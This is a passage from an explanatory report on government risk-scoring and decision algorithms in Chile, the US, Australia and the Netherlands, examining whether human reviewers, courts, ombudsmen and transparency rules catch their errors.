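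The ministry could have checked whether families identified by the model had more serious problems at the first visit than families identified by professionals. Case managers used the same scale to assess families before and after the programme, and the ministry knew whether the model or a professional had identified each child. The comparison would have been imperfect because it would have left out families that refused a visit. If the ministry ever made this comparison, it has not published the result.

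### What became of the system

Chile has made the local offices permanent, and its law still provides for the score. A children's rights law of March 2022 requires the offices to use a "targeting instrument" to detect risks early, and a decree of February 2023 set rules for that instrument. Defensoría de la Niñez reports that by the end of 2024 there were offices in 276 municipalities, home to almost 3.6 million children.

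Since August 2024 the offices have also been able to order protection measures that do not separate a child from its carers, such as entry into a specialised programme. This weakens the developers' argument about voluntary help, because the office that receives a risk score can now order measures as well as offer help.

Ministerio de Desarrollo Social y Familia's *Regula aspectos técnicos y de funcionamiento del Sistema de Información de Protección* (2026), a resolution dated 4 March, includes the instrument in a new information system for child protection. Normally an office may process a child's data in its case platform only once the child has entered the office. The resolution makes an exception for the instrument, which gives an explicit legal basis for screening families who have not asked for help. It also requires personal user accounts, confidentiality agreements and monitoring for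 suspicious use. These rules protect children from officials who misuse their files, but not from wrong predictions.

The resolution does not mention the 2019 model, and it is unclear whether the offices still use it. If they do, the model needs at least a new test. The outcome it predicts came from the records of SENAME, which closed permanently on 12 January 2026, according to TVR. Other agencies now run child protection and youth justice, and their categories may not match SENAME's.

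The public register does not show whether the child risk instrument is still in use. *Evaluación Transparencia Algorítmica* (2026), a review by Chile's Consejo para la Transparencia, records that in September 2025 the Undersecretariat for Social Assessment listed two automated systems there, both connected with the socioeconomic classification of households. The child risk instrument was not on the list. Either the ministry no longer runs it as an automated system, or it left the instrument off the register.

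### How Chile buys algorithms now

In 2022, Chile's public procurement office issued standard bidding terms for data science and AI projects. They cover software ownership, the agency's access to systems, and security. When a supplier handles personal data, the contract must state the purpose for which the data will be used, ban other uses, and set out how the supplier will return the data and delete its copies. The agency can also require an independent audit of the algorithm if it might disadvantage a group that anti-discrimination law protects.

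A 2023 directive from the same office adds recommendations on assessing risks before a purchase. It also says the contract should require the supplier to explain, in terms the agency can understand, how the system reaches its results.

These terms would have improved the 2018 tender, which gave no weight to such matters, but they would have helped less with what came afterwards. The audit is optional, and the government had arranged one for the alert system without publishing it. A clause about explanations also doesn't ensure that an agency has staff who can use them after the developers have left.

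Early evidence suggests poor compliance. In September 2025, Consejo para la Transparencia asked 18 public bodies about their automated systems, and ten reported 14 systems between them. Only four of the ten supplied any progress, results or audit reports. The science ministry's undersecretariat had no documents about the design of its own system, because the staff of a minister who left in March 2022 had developed it. Three of the five supplier contracts that the bodies disclosed were awarded directly, without a tender, and standard bidding terms are of little use for such contracts.

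## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Chile's coordinators did not have to follow the ranked list, and a Dutch official decided every application that the risk model selected. Whether these people correct the system's errors depends on the conditions of the job. In a Colorado county, social workers could consult a risk score and then ignore it, and there is fairly good evidence that children were safer as a result. In Australian aged care, the assessor who interviews an old person has been unable to change the algorithm's result since November 2025.

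### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers improve a system's accuracy only if they reverse more wrong decisions than correct ones. Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and a reviewer reverses 15 of them. If 10 of those 15 were wrong, the reviewer corrects 10 decisions and introduces 5 errors, so the total rises to 85. If only 5 were wrong, the total falls to 75. The override rate is 15% in both cases, so the rate alone is a poor measure of the quality of the review.

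To pick the right cases, a reviewer usually needs information the system didn't have. Someone who looks at the same fields as the software may spot a typing error, but will otherwise repeat the calculation less consistently. A social worker who has heard the caller's story, or an assessor who has watched a man struggle out of a chair, has that extra information. Reviewers also need time to investigate and enough training to know what the system measures and leaves out. Dutch officials saw high scores without reasons, so they could not tell which part of a file to question.

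The override must also take effect, and using it must not be risky for the reviewer. If managers treat each override as a problem, or blame staff for a bad outcome only when they departed from the score, staff will learn to agree with the score. Robodebt's compliance officers understood the fault and objected, but could not change the program. Agencies also have to accept that the software may be wrong. In *What if the computer is wrong*, a Commonwealth Ombudsman report on a visa case, Iain Anderson tells agencies to be prepared to check an automated output whenever there is a serious question about it.

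### When Allegheny's tool showed the wrong scores

A technical fault in Allegheny County provided some early evidence that reviewers can catch errors. Some of the screening tool's inputs were miscalculated, so staff saw wrong scores for some children. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared these with the correct scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score they saw was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

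The staff probably noticed the wrong scores because they had heard the allegation and could look up the family's records. The result is more encouraging than that of the experiment in which radiologists followed bad suggestions. But noticing a wrong score is only a first step, and the study mainly measured what workers did with the scores rather than injuries to children.

### The Colorado trial

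*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial that did measure injuries. It ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties and covered 4,681 children. The tool came from Rhema Vaithianathan's group in Auckland and, like Allegheny's, scored each child from 1 to 20 for the chance of removal from home within two years. Most of its predictive power came from the family's past contact with child protection. It did not use race, ethnicity, disability or the new allegation.

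Most reports in the county go to a team of about five social workers, who meet the next weekday morning and decide within minutes whether to send an investigator. One member looks up records while another takes notes. In the trial, the team read out the caller's account before opening the tool. For families in the treatment group, the tool showed each child's score, with the highest in the household most prominent, and the estimated chance of removal, which was under 0.5% for a score of 1 and 48% for a score of 20. For families in the control group, it showed no score. Each family stayed in its group if someone reported it again.

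The screen did not explain why a score was high, but the workers knew what kinds of records the model used and could look up nearly all of them. Their training included examples where following the score would be wrong. For example, state law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history. A long history does not justify an investigation if the new report doesn't describe abuse or neglect. Workers could skip the tool without professional consequences. Their notes show that they looked at the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. The investigators who visited the families did not have the tool.

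Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which depend much less on the agency's decisions than its case records do. They counted six kinds of visit that earlier research had linked to maltreatment. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool had no effect.

| Kind of hospital visit | Visits per 1,000 children without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
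|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admission | 543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 79 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 12 | −16% | 0.59 |

An index that gives the six measures equal weight fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Children whom the county placed in foster care during the trial scored only 0.46 standard deviations higher than the others, so the effect is about a ninth of that gap. The tool seems to have mattered most for the children in the greatest danger. The share of children in the worst 1% of the index was about 1.5% without the tool and 0.6% with it.

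This is the best evidence on this question, but it is weaker than the 21% fall in injuries suggests. None of the six changes is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the index only just is. Grimon and Mills registered the index's six components in advance but not the method of combining them, and they had not planned the analysis of the worst 1%. Other ways of combining the visits also show less harm, though the fall in a simple count of visits is only marginally significant (p = 0.10). Grimon and Mills found no clear change in repeat reports or removals, but the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

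For 11% of the children assigned to the tool, workers tried to open the score but couldn't because the tool was temporarily unavailable. Those children did about as well as the control group, which makes it more believable that the score caused the improvement. If something else had caused it, these children should have benefited too.

### Did the tool make disparities worse?

In the control group, hospital records showed more harm to Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children than to others. With the tool, these gaps were 50% to 80% smaller, but the change is not statistically significant. Earlier versions of the study reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills later traced to a software error. Their remaining analysis can mostly rule out that the tool widened the gaps by ethnicity, sex and income, but it can't rule this out for race.

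The study also compared how often teams sent an investigator. Among children with below-average scores, Black children in the control group were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children. When teams used the tool, the rates were about the same. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. That is possible, but the sample included only 170 Black children, and the smallest group in this comparison may have had as few as 23, which might be ten families at about two children per report. The result is a good reason to repeat the trial in a county with a larger Black population.

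### How workers improved on the score

Teams with the tool did the same number of investigations but chose different children. They more often investigated children whose hospital records later showed harm, and less often investigated healthier ones. With or without the tool, teams were about as likely to investigate a low-scoring child as a high-scoring one, so neither more investigations nor a focus on the highest scores explains the drop in injuries.

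This makes sense because the score estimates how much danger a child is in, while the team has to decide how much a visit would reduce it. Suppose a child scores 19, but an investigator visited last month and the family already has an open case. Another visit would lower the child's chance of a serious injury in the next year from 10% to 9%. A second child scores 9, but a violent man has just moved in, and a visit would lower that child's chance from 6% to 2%. Visits would prevent one injury for every 100 children like the first and four for every 100 like the second. The team should therefore visit the second child, even though the first is at greater risk. In the real county, 30% of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year.

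The score may have helped by saving effort. Without it, workers spent part of a short discussion piecing together the family's history. With the history summarized in one number, they could think about the new allegation and what had changed at home. The teams' notes fit this explanation, though they are only indirect evidence of what people were thinking. When the tool was available, workers paid more attention to family structure and changes in circumstances, and the gains were largest in complicated cases and those where the team had expressed doubt.

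Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated by score alone, or required teams to investigate cases scoring above a cut-off. Both approaches would probably have done worse than the teams with the tool, and using the score alone would probably have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children. These results are modelled because the law did not allow the county to let an algorithm decide.

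It is unclear how well the result would carry over to other agencies. The county was 92% white and richer than average, and its workers made decisions in groups. The tool reduced disparities more in larger teams, so agencies where screeners work alone might benefit less. Grimon and Mills mention a concurrent trial of a similar tool elsewhere, by Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022). That trial found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but it was too small to measure effects on children.

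### Can a human reviewer make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He cites evidence that people are mostly poor at this oversight. They accept wrong results because of automation bias, and when they override the algorithm, they often do so in the wrong cases. Green argues that when a policy requires human review, the public may therefore be relying on a protection that doesn't exist. In his view, the requirement also lets agencies adopt flawed systems that people would otherwise reject, and then blame front-line workers when something goes wrong.

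Before an agency uses a system, Green would require it to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all and to produce evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review the agency's justification and reject it.

The Colorado trial partly counters Green's pessimism, since reviewers there improved on the score. But it also supports the proposal, because the county tested its arrangement before anyone claimed it worked, which few agencies do. The argument is strongest where reviewers have no real power, as with Poland's job centre advisers. Australia's aged care assessors are an even clearer case, because the law forbids them to override the funding level.

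### What Australia's aged care algorithm decides

Older Australians who need help to keep living at home can apply for government-funded care. An assessor interviews them, usually in person, though about 24% of assessments take place by phone. A complex assessment can take up to three hours. The assessor enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which includes 11 established clinical tests. One algorithm then assigns a funding level, and another assigns a priority category under Support at Home, the new home care programme. The assessment may also result in no ongoing help at home.

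The funding algorithm has three layers, according to internal papers from October 2025 released as the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). The first covers what the person can do, such as walking or washing. The second covers how well existing help meets their needs. The third adjusts for "compounding factors" that make a case more complex than others with similar needs.

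The department insists that the tool is rule-based and not AI, according to Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care*. The national audit office (ANAO) also calls it a rules-based algorithm in *Aged care single assessment system*. But according to one of the internal emails, the third layer consists of regression equations, whose weights normally come from past data. The tool therefore seems to combine written rules with something closer to a risk score. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers but not the equations.

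An assessor recommending ongoing help at home must accept the algorithm's level, even if someone assigned level 3 seems to need level 4. Assessors may still override the result to recommend a place in a residential home or a few short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care. The department told the organisations that employ assessors that it would monitor overrides and raise any improper ones as part of managing their contracts. It promised a "supportive and educational approach", but an organisation that depends on a government contract has good reason to discourage even the overrides that remain legal.

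The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that Senator David Pocock asked officials what the human decision-maker was for. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary, answered that this person acts as a check and confirms that the information accurately describes the applicant. The algorithm does not use the notes assessors type into the free-text boxes. Those notes only help assessors write the support plan afterwards.

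Australia's assessors therefore have several of the advantages that Colorado's workers had. They are trained, they may have hours with the person, and they learn things that the algorithm doesn't use. But they can't act on this extra information. They can correct inaccurate answers, but if every answer is accurate and the result is still wrong, an honest assessor can't fix it. Some may be tempted to exaggerate an answer to get the result they think is right, which would also corrupt the data that the department uses to improve the algorithm.

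### Why the government removed the override

Assessors could override the algorithm in a small trial in 2022, and the department promised them an override in early guidance. In the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, the government decided to remove it, and the change took effect with Support at Home and the new Aged Care Act on 1 November 2025.

Its main reason was consistency. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the Senate inquiry that under the old system people with similar needs got very different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Assessors approved about 20% to 25% of home care packages at level four, the highest, but up to 60% in some jurisdictions. Pugh said some people got more than they needed, and the old programme built up A$4 billion in unspent funds. Because money for aged care is limited, generous assessments in one town can mean longer waits in another.

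This is a serious argument, because although some places may have sicker populations, a gap that large suggests that assessors were applying different standards. Allegheny's human screeners were inconsistent too. A fixed rule solves that problem, but it can repeat the same mistake for everyone with the same condition. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* describes how the tool repeatedly failed to recognise the urgency of motor neurone disease. People with this disease can lose the ability to walk or swallow within months, so what they can do today is a poor guide to what they will soon need. In June 2026 the government gave them a separate priority pathway.

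The government could have kept the override and dealt with inconsistency by, for example, requiring written reasons and investigating regions with unusual override rates. It had little evidence that the algorithm was good enough to use without an override. The department's prepared answer to how it knew the results would be right was that the algorithm was built on more than 22,000 assessments, which came from a 2023 trial. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data, mainly to judge whether they were fit for building a classification that would run alongside funding decisions. It said its review did not cover whether the system could replace a human decision-maker, and called it prudent to run such a system for a period before it affected funding.

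A commentary in Aged Care Insite points out that no studies show how well the assessments predict which services people need or what happens to them. It also argues that the errors of the 11 clinical tests compound when the tool combines them. They might, but errors in different directions can also cancel out, and only a comparison with real outcomes would show which happens.

### What the review figures can show

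A person who disagrees with the result has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider. At the hearing that Pocock attended, officials said they had registered about 800 requests since November 2025 and finalised 181, of which 24 led to a different decision. By early June 2026, Liao reports, there had been 989 requests, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. The department had finalised 606 of them. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, while 215 applicants withdrew and 102 had no legal standing. (These outcomes add up to 541, so 65 are unexplained.)

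Of the 224 decisions that the department either affirmed or changed, it changed 132 (59%). It changed the decision in only 22% of all finalised requests, or 13% in the earlier count. Critics can cite the first figure and defenders the other two, but none is the algorithm's error rate, because the people who ask for a review are not a representative sample. Someone who got too much funding has no reason to ask for one. Among those who got too little, people with a determined relative or an advocate are more likely to ask than people who live alone with dementia.

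The same share of review requests can succeed at very different error rates. Suppose that 2,000 out of 100,000 results are too low, an error rate of 2%, and one in ten of the people affected asks for a review. That makes 200 justified requests. If another 200 people ask although their result was right, half of all requests succeed. Now suppose that 20,000 results are too low, an error rate of 20%, but only one in a hundred of the people affected asks. That again makes 200 justified requests, so with another 200 unjustified ones, half still succeed.

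Reviewers are presumably bound by the same rules as assessors. If so, they can correct a wrong answer in the assessment but must affirm a result that follows from accurate answers, even if they think it leaves the person without enough care. The 92 affirmed decisions may include some such cases. To estimate the real error rate, the department could ask experienced clinicians to reassess a random sample of people without seeing the algorithm's result.

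### The inquiries and the fight over the override

The Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026, and the Australian Human Rights Commission supported it in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). Some critics were already comparing the tool to Robodebt. The comparison is only partly fair, because an aged care assessor speaks to the person, and the ban on overrides has a basis in legislation, unlike Robodebt's averaging.

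The opposition's aged care spokesperson, Anne Ruston, introduced a bill to restore the override. It would let qualified assessors change a result they believe is wrong in their clinical judgement, and would require decision notices to explain how the tool was used. Anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who thinks the algorithm got it wrong could ask for a new assessment. Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* reported on 6 July that senators had voted to reinstate the override. The governing Labor party later moved to shut down debate, according to Aged Care Insite, and the bill has stalled.

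In a smaller concession, the government added an escalation pathway for complex cases where the funding doesn't seem to match the person's needs, but the algorithm still determined the final result. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called this "a sensible approach" but wanted independent advocates involved and a clearer way to appeal. SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026) reported in early July that other critics were less patient.

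The Ombudsman published the investigation's findings on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman found the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors had no authority to replace a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and the public could not tell how answers turned into results. The Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. The department had also failed to comply with both of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations on automated decisions.

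The first of those recommendations addressed an omission the department already knew about. In an internal email a year earlier, an official wrote that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was not a black box model, but that the Rules did not contain the equations. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the Ombudsman's report. The Ombudsman welcomed the publication but was not yet sure that outside experts could use the information to reproduce a person's result.

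The department defended its testing by citing the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier law. The investigation makes a strong case that the department could not justify its confidence in the tool, but it did not test whether the results were clinically correct or how often people got a wrong one.

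A Senate committee went further in an interim report in November. According to Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, the committee found that flawed scoring causes severe delays and pushes people into hospital or residential care too early. It called for immediate changes to the law so that assessors can override the algorithm. The committee's account of the harm is plausible, but the algorithm can't be responsible for all of the delay. The audit office counted about 113,150 people already waiting for an assessment in October 2025, before assessors lost the override, with an average wait of 53.5 days. Yesil adds that an override would not fix the software's faults.

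The Ombudsman had also recommended changing the law so that the deciding official could substitute a different decision when the algorithm's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to its narrower process for complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and has commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of that year. The new route may help someone with a rare disease. But if the algorithm underestimates a common need, such as supervision for people with early dementia, the circumstances of those affected will not be exceptional, and most will probably stay on the wrong level until the government changes the algorithm or lets assessors overrule it.

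## Who can check an agency from outside?

When staff cannot correct a system, or their managers will not, the people it affects have to look for help outside the agency. Outside bodies differ in what they can examine, how fast they act and whether they can stop the system.

| Outside check | What it can see | An example of its speed | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tribunal | One person's file and the law that applies to it | Robodebt: a ruling against averaging about two years after the pilot began | Set aside that person's debt or decision |
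| Court | The evidence both sides submit, and the law behind the whole system | SyRI, a Dutch fraud detection system: 22 months from summons to judgment | Declare the legal basis invalid |
| Ombudsman | Complaints and the agency's internal documents | Robodebt: about three months. Aged care: about six | Recommend changes |
| Privacy regulator | How the agency handles personal data | Dutch childcare benefits: over three years from tip to report | Find violations and, in the Dutch case, impose a fine |
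| Parliament | Witnesses, government papers and the whole policy | Dutch childcare benefits: about half a year of questioning | Change the law or bring down a government, given a majority |
| Journalists and researchers | Whatever the agency publishes or releases, and what people tell them | Salta: a few weeks | Publish |

In these cases, the critics who found problems fastest had the least power to fix them. Computer scientists in Buenos Aires found the flaw in Salta's test almost at once, and the province ignored them. Courts and parliaments can end a system, but they usually act years after it starts. A parliament also needs a majority to act, and a government can often block one. Australia's Senate voted to restore the override for aged care assessors, but the bill stalled.

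Researchers can learn a surprising amount through information requests, as the Danish auditors did, but an agency can refuse the requests, as Chile's ministry did.

Auditors can study a whole programme, including people who never complained. Australia's national audit office counted everyone waiting for an aged care assessment, which no individual appeal could have done. But an audit is of little use to the public if the government withholds it, as seems to have happened with Chile's bias audit.

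### Why winning an appeal leaves the system running

A tribunal decides the case in front of it. If it finds that a debt is wrong, the agency cancels that debt and can go on sending the same letter to everyone else. Robodebt continued for more than two years after Terry Carney first ruled against averaging.

An agency may even come out ahead financially by losing individual appeals and leaving its system unchanged. Suppose it sends out 100,000 wrong debts of A$2,000 each, 1% of the recipients appeal, and all of them win. The agency gives up A$2 million in debts and, if each appeal costs A$3,000 to handle, spends another A$3 million. It can still collect the other A$198 million, so a manager who looked only at the budget would not fix the system.

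Agencies can also choose which cases to fight, and they have most reason to settle those that would set a precedent against them. When a claimant has a good lawyer and a strong case, the agency can drop the debt before a judge rules on the method, as Human Services did with Madeleine Masterton.

Risk scores are even harder to appeal, because there may be no decision to challenge. A Dutch parent could object when an official cut the benefit, but the dispute would be about a missing signature or receipt rather than why the model had selected that family. Most families did not know that a model had selected them.

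Sometimes the law also limits what the tribunal can order. In *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, Kate Chaney (2026), an independent member of Australia's parliament, gives an example from the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled people's support and is expected to get its own automated tool. She explains that a person could appeal to the tribunal, but the tribunal could only order a new assessment, and staff would then enter the new answers into the same tool. If the tool caused the error, the person could win the appeal and get the same wrong result again.

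Publishing tribunal decisions, as the Robodebt inquiry recommended, would help. A more direct solution is to let organisations challenge a whole system without first finding someone it has wronged who is willing to spend years in court. Campaigners in the Netherlands stopped SyRI this way.

### How a Dutch court stopped SyRI

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, linked government files to find people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour law fraud. One of its cruder predecessors, a 2005 project called Waterproof, compared water companies' consumption figures with the declared living arrangements of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. SyRI had its own legal basis from January 2014.

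The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how SyRI flagged people. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, asked the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to run SyRI for a project. A processing bureau replaced names with pseudonyms, linked the bodies' files and compared them with a risk model. The model gave points for each indicator, with more for rarer ones, and anyone who scored above a cut-off became a potential hit. Analysts at the ministry's inspectorate decrypted the hits and removed those they judged false positives. The minister then sent the participating bodies a "risk report" on each remaining person.

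Some of the indicators seem reasonable. If someone claims social assistance as a single person and a healthcare allowance as half of a married couple, an official should probably ask about it. Another example from the law's history is a person who has several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registers several vehicles in a short time. That is unusual, but it is weak evidence of fraud, and a model that gives rare patterns high scores can easily flag unusual behaviour as fraud.

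A risk report did not cut anyone's benefit and could not be the only ground for a penalty. But the minister could keep it for up to two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it. The law did not require anyone to tell people that a report on them existed. The government announced each project in its gazette, and people could ask whether the register contained a report on them.

A coalition of privacy groups, human rights lawyers and others sued the state in March 2018, and a trade union confederation joined them. In its judgment of 5 February 2020, the court declared the claims of the coalition's two individual members inadmissible, so it decided the case on the organisations' claims alone.

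The outcome of the case depended on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and goes no further than is necessary in a democratic society. The last condition requires a fair balance between the aim and the interference.

The government won several of these points. The court accepted that fraud was a pressing problem, citing undisputed estimates that included €153 million in social security fraud. The claimants argued that SyRI's projects had produced nothing useful, but the court held that the state did not have to prove beforehand that the system worked. The court did not decide whether the law was clear enough.

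The state failed the court's balancing test mainly because of its secrecy. It had refused to disclose the risk model, the indicators or the data used in each project, arguing that people would adapt their behaviour. So the court could not verify the state's description of SyRI as a simple decision tree, or its claim that inspectors had validated the indicators. Nor could the court rule out discrimination. SyRI had run only in so-called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the model would link people to fraud because of a low income or a migration background. The court did not find that this had happened, but it objected that nobody could check whether it had.

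The court also objected to the quantity of data. The law allowed 17 categories, including work, tax, property and housing, and the court found it hard to imagine any personal data that SyRI could not use. Each participating body decided for itself whether its own data were necessary, and no independent body reviewed the combined files in advance. The group that advised the minister on projects consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraud. The state had carried out one privacy impact assessment for the legislation and none for individual projects.

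The human check by the inspectorate's analysts was not enough to save the system, because outsiders could not see how the analysts made the final selection.

The court's treatment of secrecy is probably the part of the judgment most worth copying, because an agency that has to show a court how its system works can't win by withholding information. In the childcare benefits affair and in Robodebt, officials delayed outside investigators by giving them false or incomplete answers. In the SyRI case the state also withheld information, but the court held this against it.

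The state had a plausible reason for secrecy, since a claimant who knew about Waterproof could have left a tap running to avoid being flagged. That is a reason to keep the indicators from the public, but it does not explain why the state could not show them to an independent expert. The court left room for such an arrangement, because it said that further legal safeguards might have compensated for the lack of openness.

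### What the judgment left in place

The court declared that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal, so the judgment is final. Several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit.

The ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests. The court struck down only the provisions specific to SyRI. It left in place a separate section of the same act that lets public bodies pool data to fight fraud, and it said that using risk profiles does not in itself violate Article 8. It did not decide whether SyRI broke European data protection law, including the ban on certain decisions made entirely by computer. Parliament could therefore pass a similar law with better safeguards. Because the state did not have to prove that SyRI worked, a transparent system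 that was bad at finding fraud might well pass the same test.

SyRI was also a small system. The court knew of only five projects since the legislation took effect. The judgment did not cover the tax authority's risk model, which scored benefit applications nationwide.

According to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*, a broader bill that opponents called "Super-SyRI" was pending in parliament after the cabinet resigned over the childcare scandal in 2021. It would let public agencies and private parties analyse even larger pools of data to fight serious crime. The government had also promised a compulsory register of algorithms and human rights assessments before public bodies used them. OpenGlobalRights argues that campaigners who concentrate on one algorithm will keep meeting new versions of it, because the political suspicion of poor people and immigrants has not changed. That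 seems to explain why such systems return, but it understates what the lawsuit achieved. The claimants got rid of SyRI in under two years, while changing a country's politics can take decades.

### Can the public find out that a system exists?

People can't challenge a system they don't know about. Dutch law at least required a notice in the gazette. In October 2025, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees freedom of information and privacy, looked at 23 federal agencies to see how easily Australians could find out about such systems. All 23 had legal authority to automate decisions, under 64 statutes in total.

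OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* examined whether a member of the public could use simple searches of an agency's website to learn that the agency automated decisions. Staff read the agencies' publication plans and AI transparency statements and searched for terms such as "automated decision", but did not ask the agencies directly.

Of the 23 agencies, four (17%) disclosed that they used automated decision-making: the tax office, Services Australia, and the departments responsible for veterans and for health. Nine mentioned it without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy or guidelines on the subject. One referred to an internal policy, but OAIC could not find it on the website.

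The 19 agencies were not necessarily hiding anything, because an agency can have the authority to automate without using it. OAIC found outside evidence of undisclosed use at only two agencies, although its agency-by-agency results appear to show three. The real number may be higher, because a web search is a weak way to detect a system that an agency has not announced.

In one of the undisclosed cases, the agency said on its website that it did not use AI in its decisions without human oversight. OAIC discovered elsewhere that the agency used software to calculate fees in its online portal. The website statement can be true, since a fee calculator is not AI, but it could still mislead readers, who would probably conclude that people made the decisions. OAIC therefore wants agencies to disclose every kind of automation, including simple calculators.

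Even the four that disclosed their use did not explain it well. The health department's page gave basic information and a few brief examples, but the equations in its aged care algorithm were not published for another year. An old person's family could have learned that the department automated some decisions, but not why it had reached a particular decision about their relative.

The regulator deserves some of the blame. It believes the Freedom of Information Act already requires agencies to publish the rules they use to make decisions, including automated decisions, but it had never stated this in its guidelines. It promised to revise them, and a later submission by the Attorney-General's Department refers to a consultation draft.

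The act also contains a protection that few people seem to know about. An agency must not disadvantage someone by applying an unpublished rule if knowing the rule would have let them lawfully avoid the disadvantage. For example, a casual worker who knew that Centrelink would otherwise average their income might have kept five years of payslips.

### What Australian law requires, and what it may require later

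Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions, but individual statutes permit automation, often in broad terms. Since 2001, social security law has let the head of the department use computer programs for any decision an officer could make. This did not make Robodebt lawful, because a program cannot raise a debt that an officer has no power to raise.

Ordinary administrative law applies to decisions made by computers as it does to those made by officials, so a decision must be lawful and the agency must be able to explain it. The publication duties in the Freedom of Information Act are also in force. A 2024 amendment to privacy law requires organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when they use automation to make decisions that significantly affect people. That duty had not taken effect when the OAIC published its review in January 2026.

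Most of the more specific safeguards are weaker than statutes. The Ombudsman's guide is voluntary. A government AI policy, last updated in December 2025, is mandatory for agencies, but Chaney points out that it covers only AI. It would not have applied to Robodebt, and it would not apply to the aged care tool if the health department is right that the tool is not AI.

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells officials how to prepare clauses in new legislation that permit automation. Such a clause normally treats the computer's decision as that of a named person, usually the minister or a senior agency official, and should come with transparency measures and safeguards. Naming a responsible person prevents an agency from blaming the software, but the head of a large department will never see most of the decisions made in their name.

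The government has promised to go further and develop a general framework. It finished a public consultation on the framework in January 2025, and iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported in July 2026 that the government had asked the Attorney-General to lead its development. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* therefore went a little too far when it said in September that there was still no government commitment to safeguards. But three years after the Robodebt inquiry recommended a framework, agencies have no new rules to follow.

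Chaney introduced an alternative on 7 September 2026, the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill. The machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists its main provisions:

- Agencies would have to assess the risks before automating significant decisions, and in general could not automate discretionary judgements.
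- People would have to receive notice of an automated decision and a meaningful explanation.
- A human would have to be able to override high-risk systems.
- A public register would list the systems, and the Ombudsman would gain review and audit functions.

The bill would cover simple rules as well as AI, which is its biggest advantage over the existing policy. The register would also have spared OAIC most of its searching. In her policy paper, Chaney accepts some exceptions to publishing how a system works, for commercial secrets and details that would help people cheat. Those exceptions need tight limits, because the Dutch state used the second to argue for keeping SyRI's workings secret.

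The bill is not law. OPAX lists it as before parliament, but that record dates from the day the bill was introduced. Chaney, an independent, introduced it as a private member's bill, so it has little chance in the lower house without the government's support. Four of the five other Chaney bills that OPAX lists have dropped off the parliamentary agenda.

Meanwhile, the government has proposed more automation in a 2026 bill on the NDIS. The bill would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion or forming a judgement, iTnews reported in July. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, said the bill would make automated decisions harder to review and should at least have better safeguards. Chaney's bill would forbid this kind of automation, with some exceptions.

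Like the auditing body that the Robodebt inquiry proposed, the Ombudsman might be unable to switch a system off even if Chaney's bill passed, since the summary mentions no such power. Without that power, an Ombudsman who found another Robodebt would have to persuade a minister to stop it or wait for somebody to take the government to court.

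## What must the agency itself be able to do?

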